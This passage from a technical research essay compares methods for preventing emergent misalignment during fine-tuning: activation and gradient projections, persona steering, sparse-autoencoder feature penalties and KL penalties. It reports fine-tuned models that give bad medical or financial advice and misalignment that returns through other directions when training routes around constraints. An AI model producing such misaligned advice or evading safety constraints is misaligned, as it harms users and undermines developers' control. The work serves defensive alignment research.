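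A harmless fine-tune scored 1.000 under the same projection, but this does not rule out a general failure to learn, because the score counts well-aligned answers as success and the model already gave such answers before fine-tuning. A better test would be to train the model on a harmless skill it lacks and measure that skill without an alignment score.

Another possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice with the carrier absent, and that the carrier's return at test time suppressed it. The published tests do not address this, because none of Nadaf's runs tested the constrained weights with the projection left on. If bad advice appeared under that condition, the constraint would have hidden the behaviour instead of preventing the model from learning it.

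Results from other groups suggest that a projection can preserve learning of the narrow task. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* removed one persona direction while training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4%. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. This was a single training run, but a separate measure of code security is better evidence that the model still learned the narrow task than a second threshold on the alignment score.

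The same paper describes earlier work by Casademunt and colleagues, whose concept ablation reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. They find candidate directions by comparing a misaligned fine-tuned model with the original, and people then choose which ones to remove. According to Nadaf, this choice matters because removing the leading directions without interpreting them also prevented misalignment but destroyed the intended task.

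### The same projection in the weight gradient

Removing the carrier from the weight gradient changed almost nothing. This constraint uses the same formula as the write-core experiment, with up to 12 carrier directions instead of the core's eight. It stops the trained matrices from learning to write along the carrier directly, but they can still write in other directions that later layers convert into the carrier. Removing the carrier from the activations blocks both routes at the chosen layers.

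When Nadaf allowed the adapters to write only along the carrier (last row of the table), 11.5% of answers were still misaligned. Those few directions could produce a good deal of misalignment, yet blocking them had no visible effect because training could produce it through other directions. Blocking a set of weight directions that can produce a behaviour therefore may not prevent that behaviour.

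Nadaf concludes from the two gradient constraints that the choice of weight directions decides the outcome, since blocking the carrier had no effect and blocking the write core changed the behaviour. The evidence for this difference is thin, because Nadaf judged the carrier constraint by misaligned answers, which might not reveal a change as small as half a nat in the margin. The write-core constraint had no clear effect on misaligned answers either.

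### Steering away from the persona

Subtracting a persona vector during training can make misalignment worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* tested this while fine-tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs, rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

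The paper attributes this to overcompensation during training. Suppose a persona coordinate of 2 fits the training data best. Without steering, the weights learn to supply 2. If steering subtracts 4, the weights must supply 6, and all 6 remain when the steering stops. Adding 2 during training has the opposite effect, because the weights need to add nothing. A projection holds the coordinate at zero whatever the weights supply, so changing their contribution to it doesn't lower the loss.

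It is less clear when removing a direction will backfire. The paper argues that removal works when the persona is a shortcut for learning a task such as insecure code, but can backfire with openly harmful data, where the persona is part of a more distributed solution. Nadaf instead attributes the difference to whether the direction is removed by steering or by projection, noting that projection reduced misalignment from bad medical advice in the same paper. That comparison does not isolate the operation, because the paper applied projection to a finished 32-billion-parameter model but steered a smaller one during training. Nadaf's own experiments are better evidence, because projection during training prevented misalignment even when the data was openly bad financial and sports advice.

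### Penalties that training routed around

A softer approach is to penalise movement along chosen directions. According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues tried penalising changes along a trait direction, but this failed because the model came to represent the trait in other directions during training.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, had more success at first. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that are often interpretable, and found 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment. For a feature that increases with misalignment, their penalty is

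λ·max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's value in the model being trained, z₀ is its value in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless the feature rises above its original value. For features that decrease with misalignment, the two values swap places.

After one pass through the training data, a strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad data. The models' performance on the narrow bad task fell by only 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Training can therefore teach the narrow task with much less broad misalignment, at least in this model and over a short training run. Penalising random features did not have the same effect.

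With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned. It returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the penalised one, so its return did not require changes to the later layers. When they replaced the trained model's activations at layer 20 with the original model's during generation, the misalignment disappeared, which means the signal was already present by that layer. They also found new features there that could control misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 features kept the misalignment rate lower. Misalignment had apparently returned through other directions at the same layer or earlier.

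Nadaf contrasts this with the carrier projection, which still worked after a second pass. A projection is stricter than a penalty, but strictness alone cannot prevent rerouting, since holding a at exactly zero in the earlier example still left b free. Nadaf's projection also covered three layers instead of one and used a different model, so any of these differences could explain why it kept working.

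*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that projecting updates out of sensitive directions gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends training back towards them. This failure differs from rerouting, and it cannot happen if the directions are fixed and the projection applies to every actual weight update. In the write-core experiment, almost none of the final update lay in the blocked directions. The argument could still apply if the sensitive directions change during training, which is why the paper recommends tracking them.

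A KL penalty can be applied without choosing any directions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, penalised divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning data. This prevented broad misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow bad task and impaired learning on a synthetic arithmetic task. This is to be expected, since the method penalises changes to the predictions that the training is meant to change. They also cite evidence that misalignment returns after a little training without the penalty.

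Kaczér and colleagues' best method mixed harmless examples into the training data and did not constrain the model's directions. After filtering out refusals, they chose examples to which misaligned models gave a much lower probability than the aligned model did. This prevented broad misalignment while letting the model learn both the harmless tasks and the narrow bad one.
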